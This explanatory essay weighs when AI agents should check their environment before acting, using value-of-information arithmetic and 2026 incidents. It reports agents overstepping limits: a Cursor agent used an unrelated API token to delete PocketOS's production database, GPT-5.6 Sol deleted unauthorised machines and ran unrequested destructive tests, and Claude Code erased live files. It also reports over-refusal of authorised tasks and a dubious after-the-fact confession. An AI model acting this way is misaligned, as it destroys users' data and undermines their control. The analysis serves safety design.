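# How much an AI agent should check its environment before acting

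## Why a check is worth its cost only sometimes

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent runs commands on a computer, fills in web forms or changes settings in a cloud account, then reads the result and chooses its next step. It may do this for a long time without anyone watching. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a paper on when agents should abandon a task, models this loop as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent picks an action and receives an observation at every step but never sees the whole system. The unseen part can determine what an action does, so the same delete command may clear out yesterday's temporary files or destroy a company's only copy of its customer records.

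The environment state is the set of facts relevant to an action, such as which files exist, which database a password opens, or who is on a mailing list. The action's target is the thing it will affect. An agent can usually learn something about both before it acts. It can list a directory, query a record to see when somebody last used it, or ask the user. Many commands also offer a dry run, which reports what would change without changing it. Each of these steps is a check, and agents tend to have many available. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 42 simulated environments. Of the 541 tools in those environments, 365 only read or validate something.

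*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) notes that each extra step of exploration adds fees for running the model, delay, and a burden on the user. Listing a directory adds little more than the text the model has to read afterwards, while a full trial run of a program can take far longer. Asking a person is often the most burdensome check, because work stops until the answer comes and the person has to break off from something else. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) measures the burden of checking in steps: an agent with a limited number of moves uses one each time it looks.

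Agents often follow habit instead of weighing whether a check is worthwhile. In Ding and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long research questions, always asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches, and the coding agent SWE-agent begins by reading through the existing code.

### Always verify, or get on with the work

One argument for always verifying the target is that reading a database's name before deleting it takes a moment, while restoring it afterwards may be impossible. This danger became real in April 2026, when an agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS. It is also not enough for an agent to check only when it feels unsure. Song and Cai prove that an agent that probes only the beliefs it reports doubt about will miss every error it holds with confidence, so an agent that is confidently wrong about its target would delete it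 without checking.

Supporters of a firm rule can also point to incentives. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that training and testing have given agents a "compliance bias", a tendency to proceed without the information or authority to do so safely. In the database tasks of AgentBench, a widely used test suite, the grader compares only the final table with the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record's number correctly scores as well as one that looks it up. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, each extra look brings the agent closer to a step limit, past which it earns nothing. If developers select agents for pressing on, those agents will check too little when left to decide for themselves, and a firm rule avoids relying on their judgement.

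The opposing view is that people use agents to avoid doing the work or supervising it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also provide evidence for this side. They wrote 24 scenarios in which the user had explicitly authorized the action, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, carried out only 29% of them with no safety instruction in its prompt. They call an agent that prevents every accident by refusing every task "broken".

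Checks that only take extra steps can also do harm. Song and Cai ran agents in a small simulated world of interdependent tools whose state kept changing. When they dropped the agent's self-reported uncertainty from the rule that chose what to probe, the agent got 49% of the facts about its surroundings right, up from 43%, but completed only 8.2% of its tasks, down from 20.5%. Asking people too many questions creates a further problem, because someone who faces prompt after prompt starts to approve without reading, a habit that engineers call approval fatigue. Each needless question makes people less likely to read the important ones, so over-checking may eventually reduce safety too.

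Whether an agent should check before acting depends on how likely the target is to be wrong, how much a mistake would destroy, and how good the check is. Both slogans leave out these quantities, but decision theorists worked out how to combine them long before language models existed.

### The value of information

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer set out to apply the theory of utility and subjective probability to practical sampling problems, such as whether a buyer should pay to test a few more items before accepting a batch. Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of a piece of information is the expected gain from deciding after it arrives instead of before.

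Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the definition to agents that question their users. Let b stand for the agent's present beliefs, and V(b) for the expected payoff of the best action open to it under those beliefs. If it asks a question and hears the answer y, its beliefs shift to b_y, and it can choose afresh, with expected payoff V(b_y). Averaging over the possible answers, each with its probability p(y), gives

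VoI = Σ p(y)·V(b_y) − V(b).

An agent should check its environment when the expected value of what it would learn exceeds the cost of checking. Before subtracting that cost, the value can't be negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The value is zero when the same action is best in every state the agent considers possible. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) shows this for a simple two-state case.

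For one check before one action, the definition reduces to one line of arithmetic. Let q be the chance that the target is wrong and L the loss from acting on a wrong target. The check detects a share s of wrong targets. It also wrongly stops or casts doubt on a share f of sound actions, with a loss of a each time. Running the check costs c.

An agent that acts without looking faces an expected loss of q·L. An agent that looks first pays c. It still loses L when a wrong target slips through, which happens with probability q·(1 − s), and it pays a when the check halts a sound action, which happens with probability (1 − q)·f. Subtracting one total from the other leaves the rule: check when

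q·s·L > c + (1 − q)·f·a.

The left side is the harm the check is expected to prevent, and the right side is the time and other resources the check uses. The rule assumes that the agent would have gone ahead without the check, and that it loses nothing by giving up on a wrong target.

How much a check is worth can vary widely, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose one target in 10,000 is wrong, and a check costs two cents, catches nine wrong targets in ten, and never raises a false alarm. One agent is about to delete a database worth $200,000, and another a scratch file worth $5. Suppose also that asking a person catches the same nine in ten but costs $2 of that person's time.

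| Illustrative figures | $200,000 database | $5 scratch file |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per check (q·s·L) | $18 | $0.00045 |
| Chance of error at which a $0.02 look breaks even | about 1 in 9 million | about 1 in 225 |
| Chance of error at which a $2 question breaks even | about 1 in 90,000 | about 4 in 9 |

For the database, the look saves 900 times what it costs. The agent would have to be extremely sure of its target for skipping the look to make sense, so "always verify" is sound policy for cheap looks at valuable things, even for an agent that rarely errs. Asking a person is also worth it, with a net gain of $16. For the scratch file, the look costs about 44 times what it saves, and asking a person makes sense only if the agent thinks the file is about as likely to be wrong as right. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the two-cent look is worth its cost when more than about $222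 is at risk, and the $2 question is worth its cost when more than about $22,000 is at risk.

If the two-cent check wrongly stopped one sound action in 20, and each stop cost $2 to sort out, false alarms would add an average of ten cents to the cost of each check. The agent would then need about $1,330 at risk, instead of $222, before checking was worth the cost. When dangerous actions are rare, nearly all the actions checked are sound, so even a small false-alarm rate can cost more than the check itself.

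### The same policy in two test environments

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act on facts remembered from earlier sessions, when some of those facts have gone out of date. Its opening example keeps q fixed and varies L. An agent has a sixty-day-old shipping address on file, and nothing contradicts it. The agent can reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. A score based only on the memory's reliability would be the same for both shipments.

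In a comparison of several policies across two simulated environments, checking everything worked well in ToolSandbox and badly in AppWorld. In ToolSandbox, it raised task success from 68% to 75% compared with never checking. In AppWorld, it cut the share of episodes with a harmful action from 19.5% to 8.5%, but task success fell from 35.5% to 11%.

The terms of the rule account for much of the difference. In both environments, the checks stopped roughly two thirds of the harmful actions that reached them. On ToolSandbox, where the researchers had tampered with the remembered facts in many ways, acting unchecked did harm in 67% of cases and checking everything blocked no safe actions, so a high q and a negligible f favoured checking. On AppWorld, unchecked action did harm in only 19% of cases and the same policy blocked 45% of the safe actions, so the lower q and very high f counted against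 checking.

Wang and colleagues also built a gate, a program that reviews the agent's plan before execution and runs a check only when its value of information exceeds its cost. On AppWorld, the agent with the gate caused harm in 10% of episodes and had a task success rate of 28%, with well under half the spending of the check-everything policy. The sample was small, at 100 tasks in two versions each, and the agent still finished fewer tasks than one that never checked. In a separate test, they changed only the size of the loss and kept the action and evidence the same. The gate checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones. It let no harmful high-loss action through, whereas a version that ignored the size of the loss let through 64%.

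### A look that changes nothing

A check can reduce uncertainty without reducing risk. Wang and colleagues show that checking always has zero benefit for an agent that will act whatever it finds. In the database example, a clean result lowers the chance of error from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, while an alarm, which comes nine times in 100,000, raises it to certainty. The average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is still one in 10,000. An agent that deletes the database either way therefore still faces an expected loss of $20, and has also spent two cents on the check. The check's $18 benefit comes entirely from the cases in which the agent sees the alarm and stops.

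Agents sometimes see a warning and ignore it. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on tasks where something should make the agent hold back. In some of these tasks, the warning appears only after work has begun. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already seen the warning in a tool's output and carried on. GPT-5.4, for instance, read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. Requiring more checks would have done little for these runs. Their s was close to zero, however good the tool, because s counts only the warnings that an agent acts on.

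We can use the same reasoning to judge any proposed check by asking whether any possible result would change what the agent does. If none would, the check only wastes effort.

### Acting, checking or declining

So far the agent has had two choices, to act at once or to check first. It can also leave the database alone, and that option changes how much a check is worth. Deleting the $200,000 database without checking carries an expected loss of $20, so it makes sense only if the deletion is worth more than $20 to the user. Suppose it would save just $5 in storage fees. An agent that could not check should then leave the database alone. A check is now worth about $3 instead of $18, because it lets the agent save the user $5, less an expected loss of $2 from wrong targets that the check would miss.

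*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gave physicians a method for this three-way choice. It derives two cut-offs for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the testing threshold, treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold, and test only between the two. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both cut-offs follow from the test's accuracy and the probability at which a doctor would start treatment if no test were available.

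Suppose a treatment is worth giving when the disease is at least 20% likely, and a free and harmless test is right nine times in ten for sick and healthy patients alike (again, illustrative figures). The test can change the decision only if the disease is between about 3% and 69% likely beforehand. Below that range, even a positive result leaves the probability under 20%, and above it, even a negative result leaves the probability over 20%. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a patient with HIV and suspected tuberculosis in Uganda for whom the disease was so probable beforehand that a negative result would not have stopped treatment, so there was no need to test.

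How sure doctors need to be before treating a patient depends on the stakes. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors will treat malaria, which can kill quickly, on a modest suspicion, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

Wang and colleagues apply the three zones to agents and vary the size of the loss instead of the probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance the agent's belief is false, declining the task costs $10, and a 50-cent check gives the right answer nine times in ten. Under their formula, the agent should act without checking if a mistake would cost less than about $26, check if it would cost between $26 and about $770, and decline without checking if it would cost more. It should decline above $770 because a reassuring answer would still leave a 1.2% chance of error, and on a large enough loss that risk outweighs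 the $10 cost of declining.

So with an imperfect check, the right amount of checking rises with the possible harm up to a limit, then drops to zero. A better check raises that limit. If the 50-cent check were right 99 times in 100, the agent could use it for losses up to about $8,400, and if it were infallible at the same price, there would be no limit. An always-verify rule is therefore incomplete for the gravest actions unless the available check is reliable enough to justify acting on its result.

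### Deciding how hard to look before knowing the stakes

The examples have treated q and L as known. A working agent has to estimate both, and both depend on facts about the environment that it does not yet know, such as whether a folder is the right one and whether it holds anything valuable. The agent must therefore decide how much to check before it knows how much damage a mistake would do, which it can often learn only by checking.

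AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues, measures this problem with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version, while a single change makes acting wrong in the other. In 97 of the pairs (37%), the instructions and tool descriptions contain no hint of the change, and the agent can discover it only by using its tools. The order of the agent's steps matters a great deal in such tasks. When models were told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, and left the traveller without a flight. The models were also no more careful when more was at stake. They correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that would have altered something and on 61.8% of those that called only for a written answer.

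Estimating L from what the agent believes it is handling is risky, because an agent that is wrong about the target is often wrong about the stakes too. An agent that thinks it is clearing a scratch folder will put the loss at $5, but L is the value of whatever it would damage if it is wrong. If its errors land on $200,000 databases, the two-cent look is worth an expected $18 each time, including when the folder really is scratch. Even if only one error in 900 landed on such a database and the rest on $5 files, the look would roughly break even. The low value of the intended target is therefore a poor reason to skip a cheap check, unless something else, such as a restriction on what the agent can reach, also limits the damage.

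An agent that hasn't seen the state of its environment needs another way to estimate the possible losses. It can reason from the kind of action and where it is working, since deleting data in a live customer system is riskier on its face than deleting it in a temporary directory. Otherwise, a person must specify the losses in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate needs either a signal of consequences that a program can read or an explicit policy, and they warn that a badly set loss would shift the line between acting and declining without anyone noticing.

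An agent can check in stages, running a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only where the first raises doubt. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 deletions, 100 of databases worth $200,000 each and the rest of files worth $5 each, and each deletion has a one-in-10,000 chance of being a mistake. Checking a target's size and label costs two cents and shows what the target is worth, but not whether the user meant to delete it. Asking the user costs $2 and catches nine in ten mistakes.

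Acting without any check has an expected loss of about $2,005. Asking about every deletion reduces the loss to about $200 but costs $20,000 in interruptions. If the agent looks at everything and asks only about the databases, it spends $200 on looks and $200 on questions and has about $205 in remaining losses, for a total of about $605. Looking catches no mistakes by itself, but it lets the agent find the hundred databases, where each question is worth $18.

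The weak point is the first stage, because anything it clears never reaches the second. If labels identified only 80 of the 100 databases, the agent would delete the other 20 without asking, and the two stages together would catch 72% of the serious mistakes instead of 90%.

An agent can also undervalue checks by assessing each one on its own. Two checks may together justify an action that neither could justify alone, and an agent that looks only one step ahead will value each at zero. Wang and colleagues saw this in one ToolSandbox configuration, where the version of their gate that looked one step ahead let through only 17% of the safe actions. A version that considered pairs of checks let through all of them. Neither version let a harmful action through, but the average resources used for checks rose about twentyfold, from 0.06 to 1.21 units per task.

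## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses. In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database while doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes should not reach customers.

The founder, Jer Crane, describes the steps in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the keys that let one part of a system log in to another. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk that the hosting company Railway keeps for a customer's service. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Deleting the volume required an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and the agent found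 one in a file unrelated to its task.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also allowed every other operation on the account. The agent used the token to send Railway one delete command containing the volume's ID. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

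### The date, the outage and the recovery

Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* dates to Saturday 25 April. Crane also refers to a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April the day before the incident, so the agent deleted the database on Friday 24 April.

The complete outage probably lasted less than 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but the "30+ hours" in Crane's post is how long he had been waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had already restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. The gaps lasted until Railway recovered the data, which took two days according to Computing.

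Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS has all its data back, and Crane also announced the recovery. This contradicts Techzine's report that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whatever the customer's settings. PocketOS's own backups had looked lost because the delete command also hid them in Railway's dashboard.

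PocketOS therefore had a weekend of disruption instead of permanently losing three months of bookings. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect their cars. The risk beforehand was greater than this outcome suggests, because neither Crane nor the agent had reason to count on the disaster backups.

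### The checks within reach

The easiest check was to look up the volume. A token with access to the whole account should be able to read a volume's details as well as delete it. Railway has a command that lists volumes. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, shows that the command's output gives the volume's name, the service that uses it, and how much data it holds. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, another customer, alfer-svg, identified the environment a volume belonged to.

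How much the agent could have learned by checking first depends on how PocketOS had set up its storage. Abdelwahab describes the target as a production volume, in which case its environment label would have shown this. The agent's later statement raises the possibility that staging and production shared the volume. If so, a listing limited to staging might have made the deletion look safe, and the agent would have had to search for every environment that used the volume.

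From the documentation, the agent would have learned more about how much would be lost than about the target. Railway warned in its API documentation that the command "will permanently delete the volume and all its data", and elsewhere that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But Railway's page on volumes described a 48-hour recovery period, which at the time applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. An agent that read about the recovery period and stopped there could have concluded that the deletion was reversible.

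The agent could also have asked Crane, who would have known that the job did not call for deleting a production database. But if it had asked for permission to delete "the staging volume", Crane might well have agreed, because the question would have repeated the agent's mistake. He would have had a much better chance of spotting the problem if the agent had included the volume's name and the services using it.

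To apply the formula from the previous section to these checks, we need estimates the agent could have made at the time. Suppose it put the chance that the deletion would hit production at 1%. The staging environment made this unlikely, but the agent was using a token from outside its task without knowing what the token could access, and the credential mismatch was a sign that something in the system was not as it expected. Suppose losing the production database would cost $10,000. This assumes usable backups and about a day of disruption, which was reasonable to expect before anyone knew where the backups were.

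| Illustrative figures | Look up the volume | Read the documentation | Ask Crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | $0.05 | $0.50 | $5 |
| Share of wrong deletions it stops | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Harm prevented per check | $80 | $30 | $90 |
| Chance of error at which it breaks even | about 1 in 160,000 | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 1,800 |

Each check is worth many times its cost. False alarms make little difference. If the look-up also sent one harmless deletion in 20 to Crane, at $5 each time, it would still break even if the chance of error were only about 1 in 27,000. A reassuring look-up would lower the chance of error from 1% to about 0.2%, and asking Crane would still prevent about $18 of expected harm. The $18 figure assumes that asking Crane could catch errors the look-up missed, which would not be true if the agent passed its mistaken belief on to Crane.

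The table compares checking with deleting blindly, but the agent could also have reported the mismatch and deleted nothing. If fixing the mismatch would have saved a developer $20 of work, deleting without a check was not worth the expected loss of $100. Even after a reassuring look-up, the remaining risk would have cancelled out the benefit. Looking and then asking would have cost about $5 and left about $2 of expected loss, for a net gain of roughly $13. "Always verify" is therefore good advice here, but it leaves out the simplest option, deleting nothing.

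### What the agent's confession is worth

Many readers took the case as proof that the agent failed because it did not check. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It also said it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether other environments used the volume. Crane called this a written confession.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent wrote it after the deletion, in response to a demand for an explanation. A language model can reread the text of its session, but it has no reliable record of the computation that led it to choose a command. Admitting carelessness is a natural reply to an upset user, whether or not the admission is accurate. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details because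 some of them come from the chatbot itself.

The wording of the agent's statement adds to the doubt. It opens with a command in capital letters never to guess, and a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, suspected that the command came from the agent's own instructions. The agent then confessed to breaking a rule against destructive git commands, but git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent may have been searching its instructions for rules that fitted the accusation.

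Some of the confession is easier to test, because a log of the session would show whether the agent queried the volume or opened the documentation before it sent the delete command. Crane's post reproduces the command but not the full log. Even if the log showed that the agent never checked, we would not know whether checking would have stopped it. In the AgentAbstain tests by Liu and colleagues, agents often saw a warning and carried on.

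According to Crane, both Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules already told the agent to avoid destructive actions. A stricter instruction to verify every target might lower the chance of a mistake, but the agent could disregard that too, so Crane had reason to want a safeguard that did not depend on the agent following instructions.

### Narrower permissions instead of more checking

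Crane blames Railway's design more than the agent, arguing that the token had too much power, the backups were in the wrong place, and the API should not have deleted a production database in response to a single request. Several commenters on Hacker News agreed that better permissions mattered more than better agent behaviour, though many of them blamed Crane for granting the access.

Limiting what a token can do lowers q, the chance that an action hits the wrong target. If the token had worked only in staging, Railway would have refused the agent's request to delete a production volume. Crane says that Railway offered no such limits. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with access to everything.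 But the options he lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, not which operations it can perform, and Crane wanted a token that could only change domains.

Moving the backups outside the volume lowers L, the loss from a mistake. If a copy survives, the company loses only the time needed to restore it and any data added since it was made. A delay before permanent deletion also lowers L if somebody notices the mistake in time. Railway adopted this remedy within days. Its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that customers could now reverse a deletion made through the API within 48 hours, as they already could in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

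These changes also affect how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose the undo period cut the loss in the earlier example from $10,000 to $300. Asking Crane would then prevent only $2.70 of expected harm, less than the $5 it costs, while the five-cent look-up would prevent $2.40 and still be worthwhile. A narrower token would have a similar effect. If it reduced the chance of affecting production from 1% to 0.01% and the loss stayed at $10,000, asking would prevent 90 cents of expected harm and the look-up 80 cents. Good permissions and backups therefore let an agent interrupt people less often.

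Crane's demand for a confirmation step is different because a confirmation is a check, and its value depends on who answers it. One commenter on Hacker News predicted that the agent would have replied "yes" to any prompt, and that splitting the deletion into two requests would only have made it send both. A confirmation that the agent answers itself takes little effort but catches almost no mistakes.

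Another commenter had built APIs that respond to a dangerous request with a list of everything it would delete, plus a code that the caller must send back to proceed. This is more promising because the agent would at least see that the list included production data, though nobody knows whether it would then have stopped. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person, and he argued in the thread that all destructive actions should require human intervention. Someone replied that a deletion API would then have no purpose, since its users want to automate the work. For a company that deletes thousands of temporary volumes, asking a person to confirm each deletion would be expensive over-checking.

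Somebody has to work out in advance what permissions each agent will need, and a token that is too narrow will stop legitimate work until a person issues another. Permissions also cannot prevent a mistake within the area where the agent has to work. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had two volumes attached to one database at the same location, which stopped the database from starting (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer needed to delete one of them and, using the same API command, mistakenly deleted the one with the production data. Restricting the token would not have prevented this, because the repair required permission to delete a volume.

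In that case, the customer might have told the two volumes apart by checking how much data each held, but not by checking their location in the file system, which was identical. An undo period would have helped in both cases, whether or not anyone had checked.

The choice between checking and permissions therefore depends on where the mistake can happen. The PocketOS agent did not need to access production, so blocking its access would have hardly hindered its work, and would have protected the data even if the agent ignored every instruction. When an agent has to delete things stored alongside valuable data, it still needs a way to distinguish what to delete from what to keep.

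### The 48,000 files behind Windows junctions

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The report came in a Reddit post that the developer later removed, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the number of files. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, in Russian.

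The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the junctions and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were in the old mirror.

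The agent evidently did some checking, because it discovered that the existing script would not work. The published accounts do not establish whether it listed the contents of the mirror before deleting them. An ordinary listing might not have helped. The standard Windows directory command labels junctions and shows where they lead, but a list of names alone does not distinguish them from other folders, and a listing of only the top folder would miss any junctions deeper inside.

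Even a dry run could have misled the agent. If the script had printed the path of each file it was about to delete, the files in the live project would have appeared under the mirror's folder, because a path through a junction starts from the folder that contains the link. The total of 55,550 might not have looked suspicious either, since a full copy of a large project could plausibly contain that many files. The agent needed to test each folder for a link, or work out where each path really led, to find the danger. In the formula, s may have been close to zero for this mistake if the agent checked only a plain listing, however carefully it read it.

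The agent had a reason to run the more specific test. The project cc-safe-setup, which collects accidents with Claude Code, lists an earlier case in which Claude Code followed a junction and deleted a user's entire directory. Checking for links before a recursive deletion on Windows takes one more command, so even a small chance of finding a link would justify it.

Permissions offered less protection in the Windows junction deletion than they could have at PocketOS. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that on Windows it needs an added Linux layer. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the mirror would have stopped the script at the first link. One that allowed changes throughout the project, which a coding agent usually needs, would not have stopped it. A recent copy elsewhere would have reduced the loss in either case, but the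 developer had none. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the damage also made the project's version history unrecoverable.

A check can also give a correct result and still fail to prevent damage. In August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), a developer asked Claude for a script to clear out temporary folders. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete the developer's home directory, and the script passed. But the test had stored the home directory's path in a variable, and the clean-up step afterwards used that variable as the path to delete. The developer lost 700 gigabytes of files. Printing the variable's value just before the clean-up would have exposed the mistake by showing what the command was about to delete.

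## GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's tests for accidental data destruction

Individual accidents show how an agent's deletion can go wrong, but not how often this happens. OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, tried to measure the frequency during 2026. It publishes the results in system cards, documents that describe the safety tests for each new model. The cards describe a training method meant to make agents leave other people's work alone, and report that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped its instructions more often than its predecessor.

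### Rewarding an agent for keeping a user's edits

An agent asked to "clean the folder" can run commands that permanently erase files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the model was working. An agent can mistake such an edit for an error of its own that it needs to undo.

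OpenAI tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that is rewarded. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while GPT-5.3-Codex worked, and GPT-5.3-Codex earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added a prompt to the Codex command-line program so that the model would check with the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

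This reward depends on whether the user's changes survive, so an agent could earn it by checking who made each change or, without checking, by undoing nothing. Undoing nothing fails when a user asks the agent to undo its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a harder test, with long sessions in which the agent's changes and the user's are mixed together. GPT-5.3-Codex achieved a perfect reversion in 1% of cases and preserved the user's work in 8%, compared with 9% and 18% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was better at leaving edits alone in the ordinary test, but it had not learned to tell its own work from the user's. OpenAI then trained its agents directly on the harder task, and GPT-5.5 reached 52% and 57%.

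### The destructive-actions evaluation

In the ordinary test, which OpenAI calls its destructive actions evaluation, testers plant a user's changes and data where the agent is likely to overwrite them. A score of 1 would mean the agent never overwrote them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a stricter score that also requires the agent to complete the task correctly. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, of which Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest.

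| Model | Avoidance, April card | Avoidance, July card | Avoidance and correct result, July card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of attempts, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them, kept everything intact but failed the task in 39%, and succeeded in 44%. For GPT-5.5, the shares were 12%, 44% and 44%. Sol would therefore have succeeded as often as GPT-5.5 but caused damage more often.

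A change in prompting may explain part of the drop. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions urging caution. It removed those instructions for GPT-5.6, hoping that training alone would protect users' data while the model worked more independently. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the card, thezvi approves of building the protection into the model but finds the lower score alarming.

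OpenAI had reasons to want more independent agents. It tests whether a monitor can detect "unnecessary confirmation-seeking", in which an agent avoids a task by asking permission for something the user has already made clear. OpenAI lists this behaviour alongside destructive actions, so it treats needless questions as a fault too.

OpenAI used a different test for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, so the results can't be added to the table. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), agents work in email, messaging, sales and similar applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items that make mistakes more likely. Without a written policy on when to ask for approval, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. Even an agent that made no mistakes in 500 tasks could have a true error rate as high as about 0.6%. If a mistake would cost $10,000, that rate would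 justify spending up to $54 on a check that catches nine mistakes in ten.

### The deletions of June and July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group of partners on 26 June 2026 and published the full system card on 9 July. In the card, OpenAI warned that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to persist with a user's goal until it did things the user had not intended, and advised people to supervise it during long coding sessions.

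In one of the card's examples, which comes from OpenAI's own staff, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names in the part of the system it searched. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, shut down the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

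Sol had checked before acting and found three names missing, which meant either that the machines were somewhere else or that the user had made a mistake. In both cases, any substitute was a guess, so Sol was now much more likely to act on the wrong machines. Searching the rest of the system might have found the right ones, and the user could have answered a question in a few seconds.

Outside users soon had similar experiences, several of which Vaughan collects in *The Agentic Blast Radius*. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that he had not requested.

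Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, investigated what he called "a handful of reports" and replied in a public statement, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. Sottiaux said most of the deletions happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers, without the sandbox that normally confines its edits to the project folder and without auto-review, in which a second model judges risky commands. In these cases, Sol tried to redefine $HOME, a variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, but deleted the personal folder by mistake.

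As with the 700 gigabytes that Claude erased in August, printing the variable first might have exposed the mistake, but only if the agent printed it in the same session where it ran the delete command. A new value for $HOME can apply in one command session and not in the next. If the agent checked in the session where the change had taken effect and deleted in another, it would see the temporary folder's location and still erase the real home folder. It would be safer for the agent to print the full path and then pass that same path to the delete command.

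Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the deletions "almost always" happened this way, but Sottiaux wrote only "most commonly". The $HOME mistake does not obviously explain the loss of Lemos's database, which Sol reportedly destroyed through tests it chose to run. The $HOME mistake was about which files a command would affect, whereas with the database and the virtual machines, Sol did something nobody had requested.

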